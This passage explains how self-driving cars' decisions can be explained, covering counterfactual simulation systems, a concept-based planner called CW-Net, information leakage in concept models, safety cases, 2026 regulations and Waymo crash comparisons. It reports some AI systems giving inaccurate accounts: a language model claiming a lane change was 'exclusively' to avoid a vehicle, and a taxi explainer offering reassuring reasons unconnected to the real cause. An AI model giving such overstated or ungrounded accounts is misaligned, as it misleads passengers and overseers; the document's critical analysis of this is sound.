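The wet road and the van have the same Shapley value, but they affect braking differently. The van adds 1 m/s² in every situation, while the wet road adds braking only when there is a pedestrian. Suppose the passenger asks why the car braked *hard*, meaning at 4 m/s² or more. Without the van, the car would still have braked hard, at 4 m/s². On a dry road it would have braked at only 3 m/s², so of the two, only the wet road changed whether the car braked hard.

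"Pedestrian 3, wet road 1, van 1" also leaves out what a listener most wants to know, which is whether the car expected the pedestrian to step out and what the braking was meant to achieve. If the pedestrian was really a figure on a poster, the score would still be 3. That score would be faithful, since the false detection did cause most of the braking, but it wouldn't reveal the error. Atakishiyev and colleagues judge that importance scores can help justify single actions, such as a left turn, but generally cannot explain the decisions of a whole driving system.

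Engineers who use the method also have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. A car always has some speed, so "no speed" has to stand for either a typical speed or zero, and the two choices can give different values. The number of groups also grows quickly, from 8 with three inputs to more than a million with 20, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. These estimates may be good enough for a developer who wants to know which inputs a model relies on. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that purely numerical explanations have little use by themselves for people who don't know how the system represents the world.

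### Running the scene again with something changed

The comparison between the wet road and the van was a small counterfactual test: it changed one factor and checked whether the decision changed. Researchers have done this with camera images by deleting an object and rerunning the driving model. In one example that Atakishiyev and colleagues reproduce, the model's output switches from "Stop" to "Go" when a pedestrian is deleted. Other methods use image generators to alter parts of the scene and look for a change that would make the car behave differently.

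Many manoeuvres depend on what other drivers do over several seconds. A single edited picture can't show how traffic would have developed, so researchers use a simulator for these cases. The University of Edinburgh's *Asking Your Self-Driving Car to Explain its Decisions* project aims to let people question a car in ordinary language and get counterfactual explanations drawn from its own planning process. Agents Lab, which presents work by the same researchers, illustrates the goal with the question "Why did you turn instead of stopping?" Because the person asking names an alternative, a good answer has to explain how turning differed from stopping and can leave out whatever would have been the same either way.

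Gyevnar and colleagues built a system of this kind called CEMA. In one of its test scenes, another vehicle cuts in front of the self-driving car and starts to slow down, and the car moves into the left lane. When a passenger asks why, CEMA works through four steps:

1. It rewinds the record to a point before the lane change. To find out what the other vehicle had to do with it, CEMA rewinds further, to the start of the car's previous action, so that the other vehicle may or may not cut in.
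2. It simulates 100 versions of what could have happened next. The other vehicle has different destinations and paths in different versions, and the car's planner chooses a manoeuvre each time.
3. It compares the versions in which the car changed lanes with those in which it did not.
4. It turns the factors with the largest effects into a sentence.

Suppose the other vehicle slows down in 60 of the 100 runs, and the car changes lanes in 54 of those. In the remaining 40 runs the other vehicle keeps its speed, and the car changes lanes in only 4. The car therefore changes lanes 90 per cent of the time when the vehicle ahead slows and 10 per cent of the time when it doesn't, which makes the slowing a strong candidate for the cause. CEMA handles many such factors together by fitting a simple statistical model that gives each one a weight.

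Finding the car's purpose requires a different calculation. The planner scores each run on travel time, collisions, acceleration and whether the car reached its destination. CEMA averages each score separately for the runs with and without a lane change, then subtracts one average from the other. If the trip takes 20 seconds on average with the lane change and 26 without, and the other scores hardly differ, the car changed lanes to save time.

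In this scene, CEMA's explanation for the lane change was that it would "decrease the time to goal", because the other vehicle was about to turn right and would therefore be slower. When CEMA was asked what would have happened if that vehicle had never changed lanes, its answer was that the car would have gone straight on. In another scene, the car entered a junction without giving way. CEMA's explanation was that stopping would have taken longer, and that no collision would have occurred because the vehicle on the main road had stopped to turn left.

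The causes CEMA picked agreed with experts' explanations in all four test scenes. They stayed the same when the researchers raised the number of vehicles in one scene to 20, which gave CEMA 180 factors to sort through, most of them irrelevant. The researchers used a fixed grammar program to write the sentences because they wanted to avoid the made-up details that neural text generators can produce. They also translated each question into code by hand, so the tests don't show how well CEMA would understand a passenger's own words. In a survey, 200 people rated its explanations at least as highly as the best ones written by other members of the public. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, while the evidence that they are faithful comes from the simulations.

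That case is good for this car because CEMA re-ran the planner that had made the decision. That planner was interpretable, with named manoeuvres, and in the tests it had exact data on the positions and motion of the other vehicles. A real car's data may be wrong. If an engineer re-runs the poster incident from a correct map of the street, there is no pedestrian, so the simulated car drives on and there is no stop to explain. The re-run therefore has to start from the scene as the car perceived it. A sensible first check is to replay that scene unchanged and see whether the car stops again. With an end-to-end model, the simulator must also produce camera images realistic enough for the network to react as it did on the road.

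Changing one thing at a time is known to miss causes when either of two would have been enough. If a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing, it would still have stopped without the light, and also without the pedestrian, so each test alone suggests that the factor made no difference. Only a run without either one shows that they mattered. CEMA reduces this problem by varying many things across its 100 runs, provided that its simulator sometimes produces the combination that reveals a cause. Gyevnar and colleagues gave unlikely behaviour by other vehicles a small chance of appearing, for much the same reason.

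### Letting a language model choose the experiments

CEMA always compares the same list of factors, whereas AXIS, which Gyevnár and colleagues described in 2025, uses a language model to choose what to test. The model can instruct the simulator to remove a vehicle, add one, or change how one behaves from a certain moment onward, and it can look up what any vehicle was doing. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the result as text. The model then drafts an explanation and either requests another run or stops, with a limit of ten rounds.

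To explain a lane change like the one above, the language model DeepSeek-R1 had the simulator prevent the other vehicle's manoeuvre in one run and remove that vehicle in another. The car stayed in its lane both times. These tests are a much better basis for an answer than a guess from the video, but a language model can still overstate what they show. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the car had changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid the other vehicle, which two runs cannot establish.

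The researchers tried AXIS with five language models on ten scenes with up to five vehicles. All five models scored higher on correctness with AXIS than alone, with OpenAI's o4-mini rising from 3.59 to 4.23 out of 5 and GPT-4.1 from 3.00 to 3.23. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the researchers counted the best AXIS explanation from any round, chosen partly by its correctness score, while each model working alone had no series of drafts to choose from. The margins of error were also around 0.3, larger than some of the gains. Claude 3.5, another language model, graded the explanations and tended to give low ratings for completeness and trustworthiness to those that left out exact times and distances, which most passengers wouldn't miss.

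A further test measured whether an explanation helped the grader choose the car's goal from four options. With no explanation, the grader was right 56 per cent of the time. With explanations that the models wrote without the simulator, the grader scored between 45 and 59 per cent, so they hardly helped. With AXIS, the grader scored between 64 and 73 per cent for four of the five models and stayed at 50 for the fifth. The results for predicting the car's next action were mixed, and were worse than before for three of the five models. Simulation seems to have helped the grader more with identifying the car's goal than with predicting its next action.

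A model can also choose a poor experiment. In later rounds, the smallest model, Llama 3.3, sometimes removed a vehicle unrelated to its earlier tests and then based its whole explanation on that last result. The scores fell, then mostly recovered a round later. A passenger who received the explanation while the scores were low would have had no sign that a better one had existed two minutes earlier.

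Counterfactual tests have uses beyond answering passengers. Researchers apply them to the written reasons of reasoning driving models, and investigators to crashes.

### Deciding when to speak

Passengers would soon tire of a car that explained every touch of the brakes. *X-Blocks* (Zadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts explanations that people wrote for driving videos into 32 kinds of situation. Citing earlier studies, it reports that the need for an explanation varies with the situation, and that explanations during or just before a manoeuvre demand more mental effort. It recommends giving only the most important cause when time is short, which CEMA's ranking of causes would supply.

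*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that explains itself only when its behaviour conflicts with what the passenger asked for. A language model interprets the passenger's spoken request as one of three commands (drive faster, drive more carefully or stop) and repeats the command back for confirmation. A separate neural network, trained by trial and error, then controls the speed.

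At each decision step, a second language model receives the passenger's request, the car's latest action and a short description of the surroundings within 50 metres. It returns one of two labels, "explain" or "no explanation needed". It is instructed to choose "explain" only if the action clearly conflicts with the request, or delays it, for a clear safety reason. For example, the system should explain slowing down for a traffic light to a passenger in a hurry, but not gentle braking to a passenger who asked for a gentle ride. When the label is "explain", a third model writes an explanation of a sentence or two.

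The first model interpreted 32 of 33 sample requests correctly. Its one mistake was to treat a request to stop as a request for a more careful ride. This is the worst kind of error the model could make with these requests, although the confirmation question gives the passenger a chance to catch it. Braoui and colleagues judged the other two models by reading examples because they had no standard measure for them. They found the explanations most useful when the car delayed or overrode a request, and of little use when it made small changes in speed.

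The rule is sensible, because a passenger who asked for one thing and got another is likely to wonder why. But it fails when a robotaxi stands still on an apparently clear road. If the car brakes for something that isn't there, the description of the surroundings may contain no safety reason, and under a strict reading of the instruction the system should say nothing. The rule also doesn't work for a passenger who never asked for a particular driving style, because there is no request to compare with the car's behaviour. A better rule would also call for an explanation after any sudden braking or long stop, and would allow the system to answer that it had found no reason.

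The third model also doesn't look for the cause. It is instructed to mention the most safety-relevant thing nearby, in a "friendly and reassuring tone", and it has no information about how the driving network made its choice. One sample explanation, which Braoui and colleagues present as a success, is that the car is "accelerating a bit to smoothly merge with traffic ahead". But the simulated road had one lane in each direction and the car could not change lanes, so at most it was catching up with the vehicles in front.

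## The case for building the explanation into the decision

The simulated taxi's explanations could not affect its driving, because nothing connected them to the network that set the speed. Supporters of built-in explanations want the driving to depend on the explanation, so they would make the explanation from the intermediate quantities the car uses to decide. The car then couldn't choose a path without first producing its reasons.

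Suppose one clerk in an office reads each application and fills in a standard form, and a colleague approves or refuses the application from the form alone. Anyone who wants to know why an application failed can read the form. It may contain mistakes, but the colleague acted on them, so correcting the form could change the decision, whereas correcting a letter written to the applicant afterwards would not.

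Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have put something like that form inside a car's planner, in a system called the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026), one of the senior authors, contrasts CW-Net with explanations in ordinary language, which people can understand but which may be inaccurate.

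### How CW-Net chooses a path

The planner works by comparing candidate paths, and CW-Net changes how it scores them:

1. A path generator proposes several paths that the car could follow.
2. A neural network turns each path, together with the scene around the car, into an encoding, which is a list of numbers that people can't read.
3. A classifier turns each encoding into scores for named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
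4. A new reward layer gives each path a single score, using the concept scores alone.
5. The planner selects the path with the highest score.

In symbols, the selected path is

τ* = argmaxᵢ r(c(e(x, τᵢ)))

Here x is the scene, τᵢ is candidate path number i, e is the network that produces the encoding, c is the concept classifier and r is the reward layer. "Argmax" means the path with the highest score. The case for the design is that r receives information about the scene, the path and the encoding only through the concept scores, so two paths with identical concept scores must get the same reward.

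Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three concepts. The reward layer multiplies "approaching stopped vehicle" by −10, "close to cyclist" by −8 and "making progress" by +6, then adds the results.

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to cyclist | Making progress | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −3.4 |
| Slow down | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.8 |
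| Stop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −1.8 |

Stopping has the highest reward, so the car stops. If an engineer changes "approaching stopped vehicle" to 0.1 for all three paths, driving on scores 3.6 and stopping still scores −1.8, so the car drives on. The car therefore stopped because it registered a stopped vehicle, whether or not one was there. The cyclist concept did not affect the choice, because it lowered every path's score by 0.8. The evidence for the cause is also in the scores for driving on, which the planner rejected, so a display that showed only the chosen path's scores would have hidden it.

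MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. They also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the car drive worse. In their benchmarks, driving scores changed by less than 1 per cent. This is encouraging, but an average over many scenes could hide a larger change in a few rare ones.

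Kenny and colleagues also built a parallel version that keeps the planner's original reward layer. The concept classifier reads the encodings alongside it without affecting the choice of path. This version is easier to add to an existing car, but its explanations are after the fact. They are better informed than a guess from the video because they draw on the planner's own encodings, but the car would drive the same way if every concept score were wrong.

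### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. They used an early, experimental planner that, according to Tomov, had notable gaps.

In one test, the car stopped near parked cars. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they used the parallel version for this test. The test can show that a list of concepts is useful to a safety driver, but it can't support the claim that the concepts determined what the car did.

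In another test, which showed phantom braking, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver thought the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display pointed to "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov writes that the planner was "hallucinating" one based on its training data.

This case is the best evidence for the approach. The safety driver's explanation was plausible because the cone was the only obvious reason to stop, and an engineer who believed it would have worked on how the planner handles cones. The concept display instead pointed to an error about a vehicle, and would have done so before anyone moved the cone.

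Removing the cone was a counterfactual test. It showed that the car did not need the cone to stop, but did not by itself show that the vehicle concept was responsible. With the built-in version, an engineer can test this more directly by lowering only the vehicle concept's score and checking whether the planner now chooses to drive on.

In the cyclist test, the car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver reasonably assumed that the planner was taking the cyclist into account. But the safety driver then noticed that the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and became more cautious around the cyclist. Follow-up analysis showed that the caution was justified, because the planner was choosing paths that would have led to a collision, and a backup system was braking each time.

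MIT News says the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist". According to a more precise account in The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists. A screen showing every detected object would therefore have displayed the cyclist and reassured everyone in the car. The low concept score was useful because it came from the planner.

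However, the display did not explain why the car stopped. It gave the safety driver a reason to doubt one explanation, and the researchers found the real one by investigating further. In the cyclist test, the car braked although no concept triggered it, which contradicts Tomov's statement about CW-Net that if the car brakes, "it's because a given concept triggered it".

### Whether people understood the car better

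Because three tests on a track can't show how most people would respond to such a display, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study for the preprint. In it, 120 people rated how strongly they agreed with a wrong belief about the car's behaviour. Mean agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The explanations made the wrong belief much less convincing, which is what a safety driver would need.

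The researchers also prepared a fourth case, but dropped it after discovering that the path generator had caused the stop, not the concepts CW-Net used to choose among the paths. If a generator offers only paths that end in a stop, the car will stop no matter how the reward layer scores them. Dropping the case was reasonable, since there was no longer a correct explanation for participants to learn from CW-Net. But the explanation changed their beliefs in this case too, which is important because it shows that a change in belief is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

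The *Nature* version reports different studies. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and included 99 participants who passed attention checks. That is a stricter comparison than showing one group nothing, because any extra information on a screen might make people watch more closely. The researchers found that the concepts improved participants' predictions of what the car would do, including during surprising events.

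These studies used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, and The Rundown notes that a person was driving the car in the recordings for the 99-person study. The studies therefore tested whether people could learn from the display, not whether CW-Net drives well in city traffic. They also do not show that people who can better predict what a car will do have fewer crashes in it.

### When the concepts are wrong

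According to MIT News, Kenny says that CW-Net is "causally faithful" and that this provides certain guarantees about its explanations. In the built-in version, the reward layer can rank one path above another only if their concept scores differ, but the design does not guarantee that those scores describe the road accurately.

In the preprint, the concept classifier was often wrong. Its accuracy was 54 per cent. It found 77 per cent of the real instances of concepts (recall), but 23 per cent of its positive answers were correct (precision).

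Suppose a single concept, such as a stopped vehicle, had exactly those figures and applied in 164 of 1,000 test scenes. The classifier would find 126 of these and miss 38, but it would also report the concept in 422 scenes where it did not apply. Only 126 of its 548 positive reports would be correct. A display that always reported "no stopped vehicle" would be useless despite its higher accuracy of 84 per cent, so accuracy alone is a poor way to judge the classifier. Even so, more than three false alarms for every correct one would be hard for a passenger to tolerate. The *Nature* version's supplementary results also contain errors in concept classification.

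The researchers answer that an engineer may need to see wrong concepts, such as the phantom vehicle, because they give useful clues about the planner. This is a good answer when the false concept affected the car's choice, but many false concepts will not. The cyclist score in the invented example, for instance, was the same for every path. A safety driver who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road can't tell from one number whether the car is about to brake. The display would also need to show how much the concept changed the ranking of the paths.

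CW-Net also doesn't explain why it assigned a concept. The phantom vehicle might have come from a shadow, the layout of the track, or a pattern in the training data that people would never notice. Tomov attributes it to the training data, but the concept score doesn't show the cause. An engineer would have to look for it with after-the-fact explanation methods. The built-in explanation narrows that search to the cause of one named score instead of the cause of a whole manoeuvre.

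The explanation covers neither the path generator nor the backup system. Motional could easily close part of this gap by adding a separate message for when the backup system brakes the car. With such a message, the safety driver in the cyclist test would have known at once that the planner had not made the car stop. Explaining what the generator left out would be harder, because a path it never proposed has no concept scores.

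The researchers present CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of situations and with one type of planner. They report that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, and warn that an interface for ordinary use must not distract people. They also suggest covering more concepts and trying other ways of training the network.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

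A more fundamental objection comes from research on concept bottleneck models, which include CW-Net's built-in version. These models predict named concepts and then use those predictions to make a decision. Researchers have found that the concept scores often carry information that the concepts' names do not suggest, which they call leakage.

The two clerks in the office could do something similar. If the first clerk pressed harder with the pen whenever an applicant seemed unreliable, the second might learn to refuse forms with heavy writing. The second clerk would still be deciding from the form alone, but someone who read only the ticked boxes would not find the real reason. In a neural network this requires no intention, because training adjusts the classifier and the reward layer so that the planner chooses good paths, and it may preserve any small variation in the scores that helps.

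In a car, for example, the score for "close to cyclist" might be 0.11 on dry roads and 0.13 on wet ones. The reward layer could multiply that small difference enough to change the car's speed. The display would show that a cyclist was unlikely in both cases, so a person reading it would not learn that the car had slowed for the wet road. The explanation would still be causally faithful, because the score did affect the decision, but it would be misleading, because a score labelled "close to cyclist" would also reflect whether the road was wet.

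*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated the problem using meaningless concepts. The researchers generated random concept labels, trained one model to predict them from the data, and trained a second model to do the actual task from those predictions. The second model improved as they added more random concepts. It always did better with "soft" scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, than with "hard" scores, which are either yes or no. But even the hard scores carried more information than the researchers had intended.

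*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the extra accuracy a model achieves beyond the best that anyone could do with the true concepts:

Λ = max(ACC(model) − ACC(optimal), 0)

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using the field's standard test, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph has labels such as "has red wing". When the researchers gave a classifier only the human labels, it identified the species 37.5 per cent of the time. Published accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70 per cent. The labels are noisy, and a photograph can show degrees of redness that a yes-or-no label leaves out, so 37.5 per cent is a rough reference rather than a strict limit. Even so, the labelled concepts do not readily explain the gap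 of more than 30 percentage points.

Much of the difference came from the scores using the wrong part of the picture. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted a model to small patches of each photograph, the accuracy they could recover from its concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Even then, some scores for wings, bodies and tails depended on the bird's head. In another type of model, covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed the scores. A car's "close to cyclist" score could likewise depend on a painted bike lane, in which case it would usually be right but would fail when a cyclist rode somewhere else.

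Leakage also affects what happens when a person corrects a concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) introduces two measures, one for task information that leaks into the concepts and one for information that leaks from one concept into another. Both strongly predicted how models responded to such corrections. This matters for CW-Net because the most direct test of its faithfulness is to change a score and see whether the car's choice changes. If the "stopped vehicle" score also carries information about the width of the road, lowering it changes both pieces of information, and the engineer can't tell which one the planner responded to.

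### Whether leakage is always a fault

One remedy is to turn every score into a plain yes or no, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised way to limit the information that gets through. In a car, this would seriously limit the planner. "Close to cyclist" would be the same at 0.5 metres as at 1.4, and the planner would often have no basis for choosing between two paths that differ only slightly in steering. A pattern of yes and no answers across many concepts can also still carry hidden information, as the random labels showed.

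*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the list of concepts is incomplete, as it nearly always is in practice. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified the species 48 per cent of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73 per cent, and its concepts were almost exactly as accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained this second model to give correct answers when someone set its concepts to their true values, and it still responded properly to corrections. It also relied on nearly the same named concepts as the model without leakage. On this view, a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an explanation from a model that makes many more mistakes.

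That is a reasonable position for a car too, if the display shows that the explanation is partial. For a planner with separate unnamed values, the display could show that "approaching stopped vehicle" accounted for most of the difference between two paths and unnamed factors for the rest. Leakage inside the named scores is worse, because the display then attributes the whole difference to the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage raises legitimate safety concerns, since a model may rely on a coincidence in its training data and fail when conditions change.

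CW-Net's reward layer receives only the concepts, yet the car drives almost exactly as well as before. Either the named concepts contain nearly everything the planner needs to rank paths, or the concept scores also carry other information. The preprint gives some reason to suspect the latter, because the ranking of paths was 94 to 95 per cent accurate while the concepts themselves were only 54 per cent accurate. The two figures measure different things, and inaccurate concepts can still rank paths well if their errors are the same for every path. But a similar gap led Saralajew and colleagues to investigate the bird models.

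Kenny and colleagues do not discuss leakage by name in the preprint. They could measure it with a test from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the examples, so that "stopped vehicle" is attached to scenes at random. A model that decides by the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. If CW-Net still ranked paths well after this retraining, its concept names would not be a reliable account of why the car stopped. Leakage is not inevitable. In tests on image recognition, one common type of concept model leaked strongly, but the 2026 paper's own model showed no sign of it.

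*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) starts from the network instead of a list of names. It breaks down the internal activity of end-to-end driving models into a small number of interpretable components and connects these to the scores of individual candidate paths. This could reveal a factor that nobody thought to list, such as a tendency to stop near a certain kind of junction. Somebody still has to decide what each component means, and a name that fits most of the examples may be wrong for the situation that made the car brake.

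## The case for relying on safety evidence instead of explanations

Safety engineers usually begin by asking how often a fleet brakes unnecessarily and whether it injures fewer people than human drivers do. Even a correct explanation of why one car braked would not settle either question. In the engineers' view, a developer shows that a car is safe with evidence about the whole system and its record on the road, and the car's explanations to its riders are at most a small part of that evidence.

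Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars since the 1990s. In *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), a magazine roundtable, he argued that vehicles should stay off the road until they meet the industry's own standards and have a "credible explanation for why they will be acceptably safe". The developer, rather than the car, must provide this explanation, which covers every trip the car will make and which outsiders can examine before the car carries passengers.

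A car's answers are a poor substitute for safety evidence, as a finding from Koopman's own team shows. A commonly used vision system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. With a little visual noise, it missed them through long stretches of video where any human viewer could see them. If a car with that system were asked why it had not slowed down, it could faithfully answer that it had detected a clear road. An alert passenger might notice that the car had missed one road worker, but finding the pattern requires tests on many people in many kinds of clothing.

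### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones that somebody can test, and then argues that the evidence supports each of them. An invented robotaxi might have a case that includes this branch:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The car is acceptably safe on the mapped streets of one district, in dry daylight |
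| Narrower claim | It stops for people who are about to cross |
| Argument | The test scenes represent the people and streets of the district, so the test results should hold there |
| Evidence | Results from 20,000 recorded crossings, track trials with dummies, and three months of driving with safety drivers |

An assessor has to examine the argument as closely as the evidence, because the inference from good test results to good performance on the streets can be wrong. Suppose only 12 of the 20,000 crossings show somebody in a yellow vest. A detector that missed all 12 and nobody else would score 99.94 per cent, but the claim would still be false for every road worker in the district.

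The safety case must also hold after launch. If the developer claimed that the car makes no more than one phantom stop in 50,000 miles, and the fleet's logs show three, the claim has failed. The developer must repair the car, restrict where it drives, or show that the higher rate is still safe, even if the car explained every stop perfectly to its passengers.

### What the standards require

Koopman named three safety standards as the minimum, together with one for cybersecurity.

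ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that stops working. Developers list the hazards a fault could cause and rate each one by how badly it could hurt somebody, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The worse the rating, the more rigorous the design and testing must be. A driver can often keep a fault from causing a crash, but a robotaxi's developer cannot count on a passenger to do so.

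ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may read 85 on a speed limit sign altered with tape, or a network may mistake a poster for a pedestrian, while working as designed. Developers have to reduce the risk from known conditions that trigger such errors and search for unknown ones.

UL 4600, to which Koopman was the principal technical contributor, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It gives developers and independent assessors long lists of topics the case should address. It does not set a threshold for crashes or prescribe a particular technology.

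None of the three standards generally requires explanations of individual manoeuvres for safety. A robotaxi that never gave passengers a reason for its actions could meet all three, provided its developer had dealt with any danger this creates, such as a frightened passenger climbing out into traffic. The standards are also largely voluntary, and Koopman complained in 2021 that many developers would not commit to following them in any substantive way.

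### The rules in late 2026

Regulators have since moved towards the safety case. In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two regulations on automated driving, one for countries that approve cars before sale and one that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers will need audited safety management, continuous monitoring of cars in service and a system for storing data. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

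Manufacturers have a fair amount of freedom in how they prove this. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports published with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central and notes that the performance requirements contain no numbers. One requirement is that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision". The summary lists a duty to tell users whether a feature they tried to switch on is active, but no duty to tell them why the car braked.

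An October 2026 proposal comes a little closer. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group want to amend the rules for when a user starts to switch the system off and it then resumes driving. The car would have to promptly inform the user and give the reason, GlobalAutoRegs reports. This would explain a single event, but it concerns who is in control of the car, and robotaxi passengers are never in control.

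Regulation No. 185, for countries with pre-sale approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it only on 30 July, although UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote. Governments have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The other regulation does not change American law by itself, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is instead updating its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

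Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is also only partly in operation. Its rules on permits for automated passenger services have applied since 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*). The government cannot authorise a car as self-driving until it has a statement of safety principles, which the Act requires to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft for consultation in June (*Automated vehicles*, 2026). Lawyers expect the full scheme in the second half of 2027 (CMS, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

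### How many miles it takes

All these rules depend on judging how often a car does harm, and a single event is weak evidence of that, even when it is well explained. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and makes one dangerous phantom stop. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one such stop in 40 million miles to more than five in every million, a 220-fold difference. Learning that a poster caused the stop would help an engineer repair the detector, but it would not narrow that range.

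Deaths are harder still, because they are rare. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

P(no fatal crash) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent. Then λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the upper bound on the rate is

λ = 3/n

After 10 million miles without a fatal crash, the true rate could still be as high as 30 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States have a rate near 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To lower the upper bound to that rate, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a fatal crash. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough comparison for a city taxi.

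Koopman thought self-driving cars should be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers, because he expected the public to see the person a car had killed and not the people it had statistically saved. He also expected driving on real roads to be harder than testing had suggested. By the same formula, demonstrating a tenfold improvement takes 2.5 billion miles without a fatal crash, and a hundredfold improvement takes 25 billion. No company can drive that far before launch, and the software would change many times on the way. Developers therefore also need evidence from simulation, track tests and less severe crashes, and an argument for why that evidence applies to fatal crashes.

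### What the crash comparisons establish

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is more than 250 million, but the 3/n formula applies only to a record without a fatal crash, and Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths and serious injuries. For that combined group, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anybody. These crashes are common enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

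The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of roughly 180, and show by far the smallest improvement in the table. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so in many of the 88 an inattentive driver may have run into a robotaxi at a red light. In others, the robotaxi may have stopped suddenly when the driver behind had no reason to expect it, but the totals do not separate these two kinds of crash.

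Waymo makes several corrections when comparing its cars with human drivers. People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 per cent go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and leaves motorways out of the human figures.

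Waymo also counts only crashes in which something touched its car, because police data count human drivers' crashes the same way. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out some crashes caused by odd braking. If a robotaxi stops for no reason and the two cars behind it collide only with each other, the crash is not counted.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, points to the same conclusion. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there.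 Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

Together, the comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars have injured far fewer people per mile than average drivers in the cities where they operate. They do not cover other companies' cars, new cities or future software, and they provide little evidence yet about deaths. Koopman also points out that automatic emergency braking and similar features keep making human driving safer, so the standard set by the average driver is rising.

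### What a crash rate leaves out

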